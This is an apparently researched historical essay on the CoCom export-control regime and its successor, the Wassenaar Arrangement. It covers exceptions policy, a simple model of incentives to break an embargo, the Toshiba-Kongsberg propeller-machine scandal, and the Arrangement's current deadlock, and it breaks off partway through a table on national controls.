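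The French sale of the CDC computer, a Cyber 172, needed permission from Washington as well as from CoCom. The machine was as sophisticated as the B-7700, but the buyer would use it only for seismic data, whereas the B-7700 had many possible uses. China refused the inspections that Washington normally wanted. While the French government pressed for an answer, American officials agreed to accept a letter from the Chinese importer instead of a formal statement of how it would use the machine. CDC then offered to station a technician at the site for 18 months, and the importer agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access. In October 1976, 17 months after the application, Washington approved the sale and dropped its objection in CoCom. The machine arrived in September 1979 and was far larger than any computer that capitalist companies had previously sold to China.

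Although CoCom approved nearly every request, its review still delayed this sale by several years. The review also gave Washington information about the buyer and put a foreign technician in the building for a time. But the Chinese side had seen how far the safeguards could be relaxed. In 1978 China's trade ministry planned to exploit conflicts between the American government and American companies that wanted to export, and it preferred suppliers in other countries that had diplomatic relations with China.

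Members also argued about who had the right to apply for exceptions. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM computer to a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine and that its main parts came from outside the United States, so the request should come from Tokyo. West Germany, which had had similar disputes over IBM's German subsidiary, supported Japan. Washington withdrew its request, Japan submitted one, and CoCom approved it. Nobody claimed that the computer was dangerous. Later that year West Germany applied to sell Siemens computers to Chinese universities, and Japan reluctantly consented because it could not find a compelling reason to object.

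In February 1979 the State Department adopted a policy that weakened CoCom further. Under the policy, allies that wanted to sell sensitive goods to China were to approach Washington directly, "at the highest political level", and avoid discussing special arrangements in CoCom. This let the United States favour China while appearing to treat it the same as the Soviet Union. Japan complained that the United States and Britain were putting their diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures.

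### The tightening after Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 4 January 1980 President Carter suspended the licensing of high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, describes the suspension as both a protest and the culmination of several years of dissatisfaction with the controls.

In April Washington announced a "no exceptions" policy for the Soviet Union. It would refuse most applications to sell CoCom-controlled goods and stop asking CoCom for exceptions. It made allowances for public health and safety, and for a few exports that served Western security. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) reports that the other CoCom members adopted the same policy at American request. The Commerce Department also reviewed the licences it had suspended. It reinstated 281 and revoked 120, not counting those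 that had expired or whose goods had already shipped.

Some revocations came too late. In 1978 an American company obtained licences to give the Soviet Union technical data on protective metal coatings, which could improve military gas turbines. The government revoked the licences in 1980, but the company had already handed over all the data. GAO found that the government revoked the licences using essentially the same information on which it had approved them.

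The policy exempted Eastern Europe, on the grounds that the Soviet Union's allies had not joined the invasion. American approvals of high-technology exports to the region rose from $127 million in 1979 to $340 million in 1980. West German officials had told OTA before the invasion that technology sold to Eastern Europe might reach the Soviet Union, so the exemption may have given the Soviets a way around the policy.

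China gained most from the change. In March 1980 the United States proposed that CoCom treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union. Norway and the Netherlands promptly supported the proposal, according to Gong. France wanted more discussion, and its delegate used the debate to ask Washington to approve three French sales to China that it had been holding up. CoCom's members were tightening the embargo on the Soviet Union while competing to sell more to China. At the end of 1985 they let each government approve sales to China in 27 categories without asking the committee, provided the goods fell within agreed technical limits.

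Allied governments were less willing to widen the embargo on the Soviet Union. Gustafson thought the chances of winning much allied support were small and shrinking. In 1979 the United States sold the Soviet Union $183 million of high-technology goods, about a tenth of the value of the advanced machinery that West Germany, France and Japan together sold it. The allies would therefore have borne most of the cost of a wider embargo. President Reagan kept the no-exceptions policy and pressed for tighter controls at the 1981 Ottawa summit, where the other leaders agreed to consult on improving the system. OTA thought the other members were unlikely to adopt the prevailing view in Washington.

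### Did exceptions hold the coalition together?

Another interpretation is that exceptions helped hold the embargo together. Governments that disliked it could accept a strict list because they knew they could usually get permission for a sale that mattered to them. Without exceptions, on this view, they would have ignored the list or left.

In CoCom's early years, presidents could cite an exception as grounds for not cutting off an ally's aid under the Battle Act, so the ally could make the sale and keep its aid.

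Members also seem to have respected most refusals, at least openly. Even if all of the roughly 12 national interest exceptions had come between 1974 and 1977, governments would have overridden only about one in eight of the 101 refusals in those years. These figures don't cover secret sales or cases that governments never brought to Paris.

Exceptions also allowed some of the trade that the list reviews had failed to free. Granting an exception and removing an entry from the list both required unanimity, but an exception required the strictest member to accept only one sale rather than all similar sales in future. The high approval rate suggests that much of what members applied to sell no longer needed an embargo. A shorter list would have spared them the delays, but the United States blocked the allies' attempts to get one.

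The idea that exceptions were a safety valve that kept members in the embargo explains the allies' requests better than those of the United States, which made over two-fifths of the requests and didn't need persuading to stay. Washington used exceptions to help its own exporters and its diplomacy, which made its objections to other members' sales look self-interested. French officials complained to the US Office of Technology Assessment that members blocked sales of products they could not yet make themselves, then changed their minds once they could.

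The years after 1980 provide a rough test of whether CoCom could hold together without exceptions. It stopped granting them for the Soviet Union, and that policy was still in force in 1987, when the National Academies described it. No member left. CoCom also survived giving China better treatment than the Soviet Union, which West German officials had predicted might cause it to disintegrate. But exceptions remained available for Eastern Europe and expanded for China, so members that had lost Soviet sales could still hope for others. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had also made members more willing to accept a strict policy. In calmer times, they might not have accepted a ban on exceptions for every country on the list.

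## Why did members and their firms sell anyway?

Governments asked CoCom for exceptions when they were willing to defend a sale in front of the other members. Some sales never reached the committee, because a government had stopped accepting the rule or a firm had lied to its own government. The seller kept all the profit from these sales, while all the members shared the harm.

### A model of the temptation

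A small model with made-up numbers can illustrate this incentive. Suppose n countries agree to withhold an item from a rival. A member that secretly breaks the agreement is the only seller and earns M a year. Once the rival has the item, every member, including the seller, suffers harm worth H a year. After L years the others discover the sale. The harm is already done, so they have no reason to hold back, and all n members sell the item and split M equally.

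Let d be the weight that a government puts on next year compared with this year. If d is 0.8, a gain of 10 next year is worth as much to it as a gain of 8 now. A member that abstains, while the others abstain too, gains nothing and loses nothing. A member that sells gets M − H a year for the first L years and M/n − H a year from then on. If the government weights each year by d and adds them all up, selling is worth

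((M − H)(1 − d^L) + (M/n − H)d^L) / (1 − d)

Abstaining pays when this is zero or less, which simplifies to

d^L ≥ (M − H) / (M(1 − 1/n))

The table gives the lowest d at which a member of a four-country coalition abstains when H is 4.

| Yearly profit of a lone seller (M) | Discovery after 1 year | Discovery after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | any d | any d |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
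| 20 | none | none |

When the whole trade is worth less than the harm a sale does to each member (M is below H), nobody wants to sell. When M is 6 and H is 4, a government that expects to be discovered within a year abstains even if it cares less than half as much about next year as about this one. If it expects discovery to take five years, it abstains only if it cares almost as much about next year as about this one. When M is 20, no agreement can hold, because each member's quarter of the trade is worth 5 and the harm is still 4, so the members would be better off if they all sold.

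The calculation assumes that everyone else is abstaining. If another member already sells the item, the harm happens anyway and a member gains nothing by abstaining. A member that believes the others are selling, whether or not they are, has the same reason to sell.

With CoCom's fifteen members instead of four, the threshold in the table falls from 0.44 to 0.36, because each seller's share after the collapse is smaller. But all fifteen governments have to meet that threshold, and one impatient government is enough for the embargoed country to get the item.

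If the seller also pays a one-off penalty F on discovery, the bottom of the fraction becomes M(1 − 1/n) + (1 − d)F. If M is 12 and d is 0.8, a penalty of 5 deters a sale that the others would discover after one year. If discovery takes five years, the penalty has to be 77, which is more than six years' profit.

The model treats each member as a single decision-maker, but firms usually make the sales, and a firm suffers almost none of the harm. If H is zero, the formula requires d to be greater than 1, which is impossible. A firm that considers only its own profit will therefore sell unless its government punishes it.

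The political scientist Lisa Martin, in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), separates coalitions like the one in the model from those in which one state wants sanctions far more than the rest and has to push them. She found that governments cooperate more when an international organisation has called for the sanctions and when the leading state bears heavy costs itself. Daniel Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), found that many coalitions form and then fail because governments give in to their exporters or to offers from the target, and that an international organisation's support makes this less likely. Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), puts more weight on American leadership, including whether Washington kept to its own rules at home.

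CoCom was the kind of organisation Martin and Drezner describe, but it could do little to speed up the discovery of violations. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who pressed hardest for tighter controls in the 1980s, complained that it had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000.

### Britain breaks the China embargo

In May 1951, while Chinese troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, the UN General Assembly asked governments to stop sending China arms, oil and other strategic goods. CoCom's China list covered more goods than the UN request did, and more than CoCom's own Soviet list. The fighting ended in July 1953, but when CoCom shortened the Soviet list in August 1954, American opposition kept the China list long. British firms could then sell some goods to Moscow that they could not sell to Peking. Officials called this gap the China differential.

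British ministers argued that the differential kept very little from China, because the Soviet Union could buy the goods and pass them on. If so, British restraint did almost nothing to reduce the harm. Countries outside the coalition also sold to China. In 1952 Ceylon agreed to exchange rubber for Chinese rice, while Britain stopped its own colony of Malaya from selling China rubber.

Britain first made freer use of exceptions, and in the spring of 1957 it tried to persuade the other members to abolish the differential. The United States offered to shorten the China list but not to merge it with the Soviet one. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would now apply the Soviet list to China. Japan and most of the other members did the same within months. The United States kept its own almost total embargo on China until 1971.

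Britain acted openly, so it was never the only seller. In the model, an open break benefits a member only if its share of the trade is worth more than the harm. China took well under 1% of British exports, so the profit was small, and the decision to allow the sales makes more sense if ministers thought the danger was negligible.

The other members' response fits the model less well. They followed Britain in dropping the China list, but they and Britain kept applying the Soviet list. Governments seem to have treated the two lists as separate agreements and abandoned only the one they thought useless. The US government said it was disappointed but did not punish Britain. President Eisenhower doubted that the extra controls on China were worth a quarrel with allies.

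### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

The most notorious secret sale in CoCom's history involved two firms rather than a government. Other navies can track a submarine by the noise of its propeller, whose twisted blades are hard to cut accurately. A milling machine shapes metal with a rotating cutter, and a computer called a numerical controller steers the machine. Each direction in which the machine can move or tilt counts as an axis. In the early 1980s CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of controllers that steered more than two axes at once, although governments commonly allowed three if a firm applied.

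Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, dates the first contact to the autumn of 1979. Tekmashimport, a Soviet import agency, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of large milling machines. Wako brought in Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba Corporation. Japanese officials were already watching Wako because it traded with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export. The Soviet buyers insisted on equipment that CoCom prohibited, and on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both agreed.

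*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes five contracts from 1981. In the first, C. Itoh sold Tekmashimport four milling machines with five years of servicing and spare parts. Kongsberg signed one contract with Tekmashimport for a controller and its servicing, and another with Toshiba Machine to supply the controllers for installation in the machines. In the other two, Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine each promised Wako a finder's fee. Toshiba Machine made a second sale on its own two years later. The table combines details from Wicken, King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) and The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*.

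| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Date of sale | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Machines | four, each steering nine axes at once | four, each steering five axes at once |
| Price | about $17 million, plus about $2 million to Kongsberg | $10.7 million |
| What Toshiba Machine told officials | two-axis machines for boring and drilling | drilling machines |
| Delivery | 1983 to mid-1984 | 1984 |

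The machines in the first sale were two storeys high, weighed more than 100 tonnes each and could shape propellers up to 11 metres across. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a model called the TDP 70/110 to improve the electricity supply in Leningrad. Wrubel notes that this model did not appear in the firm's sales brochures. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was selling the two-axis version of its NC2000 controller. The equipment went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad.

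The firms shipped the machines directly, whereas smugglers usually sent goods through a third country. Customs officers in both countries relied on the exporters' own documents. MITI granted licences with no other department checking its decisions, and it had a record of putting exports first. It had earlier let the shipbuilder IHI sell the Soviet Union a $48.6 million floating dock, although Japan's Defence Agency warned that the dock had military uses. According to a Japanese newspaper report that Wrubel cites, a MITI official had given Toshiba Machine a memo on how to get round CoCom's rules.

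### Why Kongsberg accepted

Kongsberg's computer division had lost money nearly every year and was under threat of closure when it signed the contract. About 30% of its controller sales went to Eastern Europe in the early 1980s. Bernard Green, the British manager who ran those sales, told police that Kongsberg would not have won the Toshiba order if it had kept to CoCom's rules. Police found no sign that any employee had profited personally. The company shut the division in 1985, before anyone discovered the sale. In the model, a division that may close within a year has a very low d, so it has little reason to worry about what other members might discover five years later.

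Wicken adds some reasons that are harder to measure. Kongsberg's salesmen spent over 100 days a year in Eastern Europe and made friends among their customers, who were often engineers too. Many engineers disliked political limits on technology. They also suspected that the United States used CoCom to help its own computer firms, since American machines seemed to get through more easily than Norwegian ones. Norwegian governments had encouraged trade with the East, and breaking CoCom's rules was not a crime under Norwegian law, so police could charge Green only with giving the trade ministry false information.

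Kongsberg had also taken a risk on an earlier order. In 1975 or 1976 it agreed to supply a factory at Volgodonsk that made equipment for nuclear power stations, and the contract grew to 58 controllers. Three of them were computerised controllers of a kind that CoCom then made clear members could not sell to the bloc. Kongsberg delivered those three anyway. Wicken thinks it probably did so because it feared losing the whole contract.

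### Did French sales change Toshiba's mind?

Other Western firms had supplied similar machines first. Between 1974 and 1976 Kongsberg sold 32 controllers, most of which went to the Soviet Union on five-axis milling machines made by the French firm Ratier-Forest, later called Forest Line. The machines cut ship propellers and turbine blades, and some went to the Baltic shipyard. When CoCom's members discussed the sales in 1976, the French delegation said it had not submitted them because it disagreed with the Americans and British that the embargo covered the whole package. CoCom's rules mentioned numerical controllers but not the newer computerised kind. In 1983 and 1984 Forest Line sold the Soviet Union ten more five-axis machines with Kongsberg controllers, and this time Kongsberg knowingly gave Norwegian officials false information.

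Toshiba Corporation hired an American law firm to investigate its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine. The law firm reported in September 1987 that Toshiba Machine's employees had seen Forest Line machines in the Soviet Union while installing their own. At the Baltic shipyard they saw one cutting a "very twisted propeller" suitable for a quiet submarine. Some of the employees defended the sale by saying they believed other countries broke the rules too.

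This belief resembles the case in the model where another member is already selling, but the dates make it a weak explanation for the first sale. The employees saw the French machines in 1983, two years after Toshiba Machine signed the contract. They may have heard about French sales earlier, and seeing the machines could have made it easier to go ahead with the later deliveries. Toshiba also had an interest in spreading the blame, since Congress was then considering a ban on its products.

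An American firm lost business to French competitors that had sold to the Soviet Union without CoCom's approval. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company of Ohio applied to sell the Soviets ten presses for shaping metal. Washington refused, then changed its mind because France could supply similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French firms had exported such presses without asking CoCom. But France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the argument that the Soviets could get the presses elsewhere and refused the request. (The Office of Technology Assessment's totals show no refusals of American requests between 1974 and 1977, so this decision may have come later.)

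Norwegian police later examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974. They concluded that 112 broke CoCom's rules, all but the 29 that steered only two axes. Wicken counts 17 that clearly gave the Soviet Union more than CoCom would have accepted: three for Volgodonsk, ten on French machines and four on Toshiba's. He excludes the 32 that Kongsberg sold before CoCom clarified its rules in 1976, and the three-axis controllers, which governments usually licensed but for which Kongsberg had not applied properly.

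The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* exaggerated when it said 140 devices had helped make silent propellers, because 58 of them went to Volgodonsk. But the police report supports the State Department's comment about a "durable and well-established pattern of involvement by several Western corporations". Kongsberg sold most of the controllers to machine makers in other Western countries, which fitted them to their own products and re-exported them.

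### How the sale came to light

Kazuo Kumagai ran Wako's Moscow office until the firm dismissed him. He reportedly threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. King's College London also gives another account, in which the Pentagon worked out the sale after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Both accounts may be true. If Kumagai's letter was the first warning, discovery came nearly five years after the first contract was signed and depended on a quarrel between an employee and his firm.

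Even then the two governments were slow to find the truth. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine in early 1986, employees lied and destroyed documents, and MITI closed the case. Two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo in December 1986 to present the evidence, and American officials told Norway in January 1987. The Norwegian trade ministry reviewed Kongsberg's export applications and found nothing wrong, because these were the same false papers it had already approved. Norwegian officials were also sceptical because some of Washington's earlier accusations had proved unfounded.

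On 20 March 1987 the *Washington Times* published the story. Wicken thinks the leak probably came from the Pentagon's export-control office. The office, then run by Perle, was fighting a bill in Congress to relax controls on exports to other CoCom countries. Perle told Congress that the bill would open the way to "dozens of Toshibas".

### Were the propellers quieter before the sale?

American officials disagreed about how much the machines had helped the Soviet navy. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger blamed them for a serious loss to the West, and some politicians claimed the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its earlier level. Estimates of the cost of restoring the American advantage ranged from $1 billion to $30 billion.

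When Toshiba's lawyers pointed to the French machines, a government source told the Los Angeles Times (*Toshiba*) that "the submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". By the following March, American authorities had made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the newspaper's *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

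Other evidence suggests the machines were at most one cause. Navy Secretary John Lehman put much of the blame on John Walker, an American sailor who had spied for Moscow for 17 years. Norwegian defence researchers thought Soviet submarines had been getting steadily quieter since the late 1960s, with noise halving about every three years. At that rate it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years without any sudden change. The shipyard had only two of the large machines in place by December 1983, while the Soviet navy introduced several quieter classes of submarine between 1981 and 1985. Some of those submarines must have been designed and built before the machines could have made any difference.

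Wicken reports that most nuclear submarine noise probably came from the submarines' machinery rather than their propellers. American yards still finished propellers largely by hand, and experts in both countries thought Soviet workers could make quiet ones the same way. The Norwegian government and the director of its defence research institute thought the imported machines mattered mainly because they let the Soviet Union make good propellers in quantity, for a fleet of about 300 submarines. This account of the damage seems the most plausible. The Soviet military did gain, but much less than Congress had heard.

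Even $1 billion of damage would be more than thirty times what the Soviet Union paid for all eight machines. Japan and Norway are both close to major Soviet submarine bases, so each would have suffered part of the damage. Neither government had a reason to approve such a trade, and there is no evidence that either knowingly did. In the model, governments in this position don't sell, even without any threat from the others. The failure was in each government's control over its own firms.

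### The penalties

In May 1987 MITI barred Toshiba Machine from trading with fourteen communist countries for a year, stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools to them for three months, and sent Wako a warning letter. King's College London estimates the cost of the ban to Toshiba Machine at over $100 million, more than three times the price of the eight machines. The actual cost was probably lower, because Japan later lifted the ban for exports to China. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, and in July so did the chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation, which said it had known nothing about the sale.

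The criminal penalties were much lighter. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year. Prosecutors had brought the case over spare parts and software because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out before the arrests.

Norway charged Green in April 1987, closed the subsidiary that sold to the East, and replaced Kongsberg's chief executive. Norway's time limit for prosecution was two years, and it expired on 4 June, the day after police finished their first investigation. They had looked into eight people and charged one. In both countries, the threat of prosecution was weak from the start, because sellers who kept a sale secret for a few years could no longer be prosecuted for it.

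Members of Congress wanted a severe penalty, and several smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers in front of the press. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 for Senator Jake Garn's amendment to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including their parent companies and subsidiaries, for two to five years. Toshiba's American business was worth about $2.3 billion a year, more than eighty times the price of the machines. Some supporters of the ban cared at least as much about the American trade deficit with Japan as about submarines.

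The Reagan administration opposed the amendment. Its main argument, set out in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), was that mandatory sanctions would discourage allies from cooperating and invite them to retaliate against American firms. Wrubel argues that American export law did not cover the machines because they contained no American goods or technology, and that Japan and Norway should have had the first chance to punish their own firms. IBM, General Electric, Motorola and other large American companies lobbied against the ban because they relied on Toshiba's parts. Apple had no other source for the printer in its desktop publishing system. Norway's defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, went to Washington to lobby Congress.

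Congress passed a narrower version in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988. For three years it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, which Norway had already closed. It also barred the American government from buying from either firm or its parent company. Toshiba Corporation could still sell to American consumers. The Act also required the president to impose similar sanctions for two to five years on foreign firms whose future breaches of CoCom's rules substantially strengthened the Soviet bloc in important military technologies.

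### The reforms after 1987

Japan and Norway moved quickly to change their laws, partly to persuade Congress that American sanctions were unnecessary. The Norwegian government announced a new export control law in June 1987, and the Japanese parliament passed its amendments in September.

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: longest prison sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Japan: time limit for prosecution | 3 years | 5 years |
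| Japan: longest ban on trading | 1 year | 3 years |
| Norway: time limit for prosecution (proposed) | 2 years | 10 years |

The longer time limits for prosecution may have mattered most. About four years passed between the first deliveries to Leningrad and the arrests in Japan, so the new Japanese limit would have only just covered the sale of the machines. Norway's proposed law also covered services, technology and goods in transit, allowed prosecutors to charge companies and accomplices, and set a maximum sentence of five years.

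Japan and Norway both planned to hire more people to check exports. In July, Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, promised in Washington to double his export-control staff to 80, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says*. The US Commerce Department had more than 500. Norway had only six officials overseeing licences. It planned to add four more, put five to ten specialists in its customs service, and randomly check firms' internal procedures. Those checks could have caught a false description that a reader of the application would miss.

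Toshiba Corporation set up Japan's first internal programme to check strategic exports and required its 300 or so subsidiaries to get approval for them. Other Japanese firms, including Nissan, set up their own checks. The American and Japanese navies began joint research on detecting submarines, and American officials discussed similar work with Norway. At a special meeting in July 1987, CoCom's members agreed to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement.

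In the model, every member sells once a sale is discovered, but after 1987 governments kept to the rule. They could treat the sale as a crime by a few employees rather than a decision by an ally, so it gave other members no excuse to abandon the rule. The American threat also gave Japan and Norway a strong reason to show that they could enforce it. But each government still did its own enforcement, and CoCom still had no independent way to find out whether a government was checking its exporters' claims.

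## Why did CoCom end, and why is the Wassenaar Arrangement weaker?

CoCom ended less than seven years after the Toshiba scandal. In 1987 its members promised one another stricter enforcement, but by the summer of 1990 they were dismantling the embargo list.

### The cuts of 1990 and 1991

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in the second half of 1989. On 2 May 1990 President George H. W. Bush proposed that CoCom immediately relax its rules on computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, then write a new industrial list from scratch. In *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, McLaughlin (1990) reports that the proposal would lift controls on computers about as fast as an IBM personal computer and on machine tools that cut to within two or three microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The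 earlier limit for sales to the Soviet Union was about ten microns.

The members accepted the proposal in Paris that June. According to Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, they agreed to delete 30 of the list's 116 entries, and eight more soon afterwards. If the counts are comparable, the list lost 38 entries in about six weeks, after losing 33 in the fourteen years since 1976. The United States kept eight of the first 30 on its own list because it worried about the spread of missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 a "core list" of eight categories, from electronics to propulsion, replaced the old industrial list. A newspaper estimate cited by Raanan put the planned core list at 8,000 to 10,000 products, down from at least 130,000.

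CoCom also offered easier treatment to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia if they stopped Western technology from leaking to the Soviet Union and ended intelligence cooperation with Moscow.

Companies that wanted the new markets, including IBM, Digital Equipment and AT&T, pressed for looser controls. So did West Germany, where members of parliament had proposed in 1989 that CoCom be abolished. Exports made up 20 to 40% of national income in most CoCom countries and only about 8% in the United States, so the reopening of Eastern Europe mattered more to the allies. A US House committee also saw a political reason to loosen controls, because it thought Poland and Hungary would struggle to stay independent of Moscow without working telephones and modern computers.

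McLaughlin objected that the Soviet Union still had 30,000 nuclear warheads, roughly 50,000 tanks and 4.5 million troops, and wanted CoCom to relax its rules only as Moscow cut its forces. The members relaxed them without waiting for those cuts. By June 1990 their view of Moscow's intentions had changed, though its arsenal was almost as large as before.

### Bringing the former targets in

After the Soviet Union broke up, CoCom's members tried to turn the countries they had embargoed into partners. A high-level meeting in June 1992 set up a cooperation forum, in which reforming countries would build their own export controls and CoCom would relax its restrictions on them in return. Nonproarchive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), which summarises a British government paper, shows that Britain wanted to begin with modest procedural changes. Countries could later come off the list of targets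 if their controls worked and they made progress on democracy and arms control.

The forum left CoCom in place, with its members still judging their former enemies, and many people in those countries saw it as a relic of the Cold War. American officials had meanwhile come to think that the embargo was slowing the growth of markets in Russia and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian work. Accounts differ on who first sought to end CoCom. *The Reincarnation of COCOM* (Lipson 1999) reports that the American delegation traced the decision to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while a journalist who followed the subject said that Germany had demanded it. Lynn Davis, then an under secretary of state, told Congress that Washington had proposed a replacement to its allies in mid-1993.

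On 16 November 1993 the 17 members of CoCom met in The Hague and agreed to end it. A British minister told Parliament that the deadline was 31 March 1994 and that the details of the new arrangements were still undecided.

CoCom closed on schedule, and its successor began work more than two years later. Some officials called the interval "NoCom". Governments agreed to keep using the old CoCom lists, but each applied them at its own discretion and could no longer block another's sales.

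Russia was the main cause of the delay. It had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, and at the end of 1994 Washington reportedly wanted to found the new body without Russia. European governments thought this would deprive the body of legitimacy, and they were willing to settle the issue of the Iranian sales later. The United States gave way in June 1995. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own chronology, the agreement to establish it was reached on 19 December 1995 in Wassenaar, the Netherlands.

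The first full meeting, in Vienna in April 1996, broke down over undercutting, which means selling a buyer something another member has refused to sell it. The Russians wanted to report such a sale only after completing it, while everyone else wanted governments to report it when they issued the licence. Washington refused to set up a secretariat until the Russians gave way, and one delegate said his side could not accept "a sham of an organization". In July the Russians accepted the April text, and 33 countries founded the Arrangement.

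### What Washington asked for and what it got

The United States wanted named targets, early warning of other members' sales, and some restraint on undercutting. It got a weak version of each.

France and Germany resisted naming Iran and Iraq as targets. The founding document states that the Arrangement is not directed against any state and will not impede genuine civilian trade. Washington did obtain an informal understanding, insisting that members have national policies against selling arms and sensitive technology for military use to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Casey quotes Davis as saying that all members had such policies.

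American negotiators worked in a small group with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia on rules for consulting one another before arms sales, but the French and Russians resisted the American conditions. Under Wassenaar's founding document, in a copy published by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, members exchange information "on a voluntary basis" and each decision to sell or refuse is a member's "sole responsibility". Only half of the members reported their dual-use sales in the first exchange, in September 1996, though many more took part the following March.

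The undercutting rule is the clearest partial success. A member that licenses a sale "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused in the past three years must tell that member within 60 days, and preferably within 30. As Lipson sets out the rule, the licensing member has no duty to consult before approving the sale, so the goods may already have left when the other member is told. Casey, however, describes the rule as a duty to consult first. The rule covers only the most sensitive items, and the American government was still trying to extend it in 2000.

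| | CoCom, 1949–1994 | Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | No named state |
| Members | 17 at most, nearly all in NATO | 33 at first, now 42, including Russia |
| Changes to the list | Unanimous | By consensus, which gives each member a veto |
| Veto over another member's sale | Yes, for the most sensitive goods | None |
| Who licenses a sale | The exporter's government, after CoCom's approval where the rules required it | The exporter's government alone |
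| Information | Requests before a sale, reviewed weekly | Voluntary reports twice a year on sales and refusals to non-members, plus undercutting notices |
| Undercutting a refusal | Forbidden | Allowed, with notice afterwards for the most sensitive items |
| Publicity | Lists and meetings secret | Lists published |

Sharing information can even help a member that wants to sell. Lipson quotes a report that Moscow wanted to use other members' refusals as leads for its own exporters. A government that reports a refusal identifies a willing buyer, so the notices work as intended only if the other members also want to refuse that buyer.

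Some of Wassenaar's weakness began within the American government. An early American idea was to merge the new body with the groups that control nuclear, chemical and missile technology, which might have given it more political weight. The idea failed because the American agencies that ran the separate groups did not want to give up their authority.

In his April 2000 testimony, *Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, Holum, a senior State Department adviser, told senators who wanted CoCom's powers back that Wassenaar "is not, and cannot be, COCOM". He also said that "our allies simply would not agree to" restoring the veto over other countries' exports, according to USIA (2000), the American government's information service.

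### Why the list is stuck

CoCom also required unanimous consent to change its list, so the unanimity rule alone does not explain Wassenaar's deadlock. A government that held out in CoCom was an ally, and American diplomats could usually find something to offer it. Wassenaar's members include Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022, as well as Ukraine and most of the countries that arm it.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the control lists and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the Swedish peace research institute's 2026 yearbook, says a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions in 2025. The other members can't remove Russia, because the Arrangement has no procedure for expelling members and Russia would not vote for its own removal. According to an analysis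 reported by WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, Russia stays for the status, to stop others from directing the Arrangement against it, and to block proposals that might harm its interests.

Russia can also keep new members out. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document saying that Russia has been obstructing admissions for some time, even for countries that meet every condition.

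The list still changes in small ways. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. It does not mention quantum computers or advanced chips. The members' next annual meeting was due in December 2026.

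Removing Russia would not turn Wassenaar into a coalition against China. China is neither a member nor a named target, so when an item is added to the control list, members only have to require a licence to export it, and they can approve every Chinese order. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't a member either, although negotiators considered admitting it in 1994.

The deadlock matters mainly because so many governments copy the lists. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of the Wassenaar secretariat, called them a global standard and a public good that any country may use, and said the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 non-members. Because the text is shared, Japanese and German customs officers look for the same machine. When the members can't agree to add a technology, other governments have no common entry for it to copy.

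### The same controls, one country at a time

Western governments got round the deadlock by writing the blocked entries into their own laws. Technical experts had already discussed many of them in Vienna, so governments could use similar wording without a formal decision. Spain was among the first to do so, in May 2023.

| Government | When | Main controls adopted outside Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
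| Netherlands | September 2023 | Advanced chipmaking machines |
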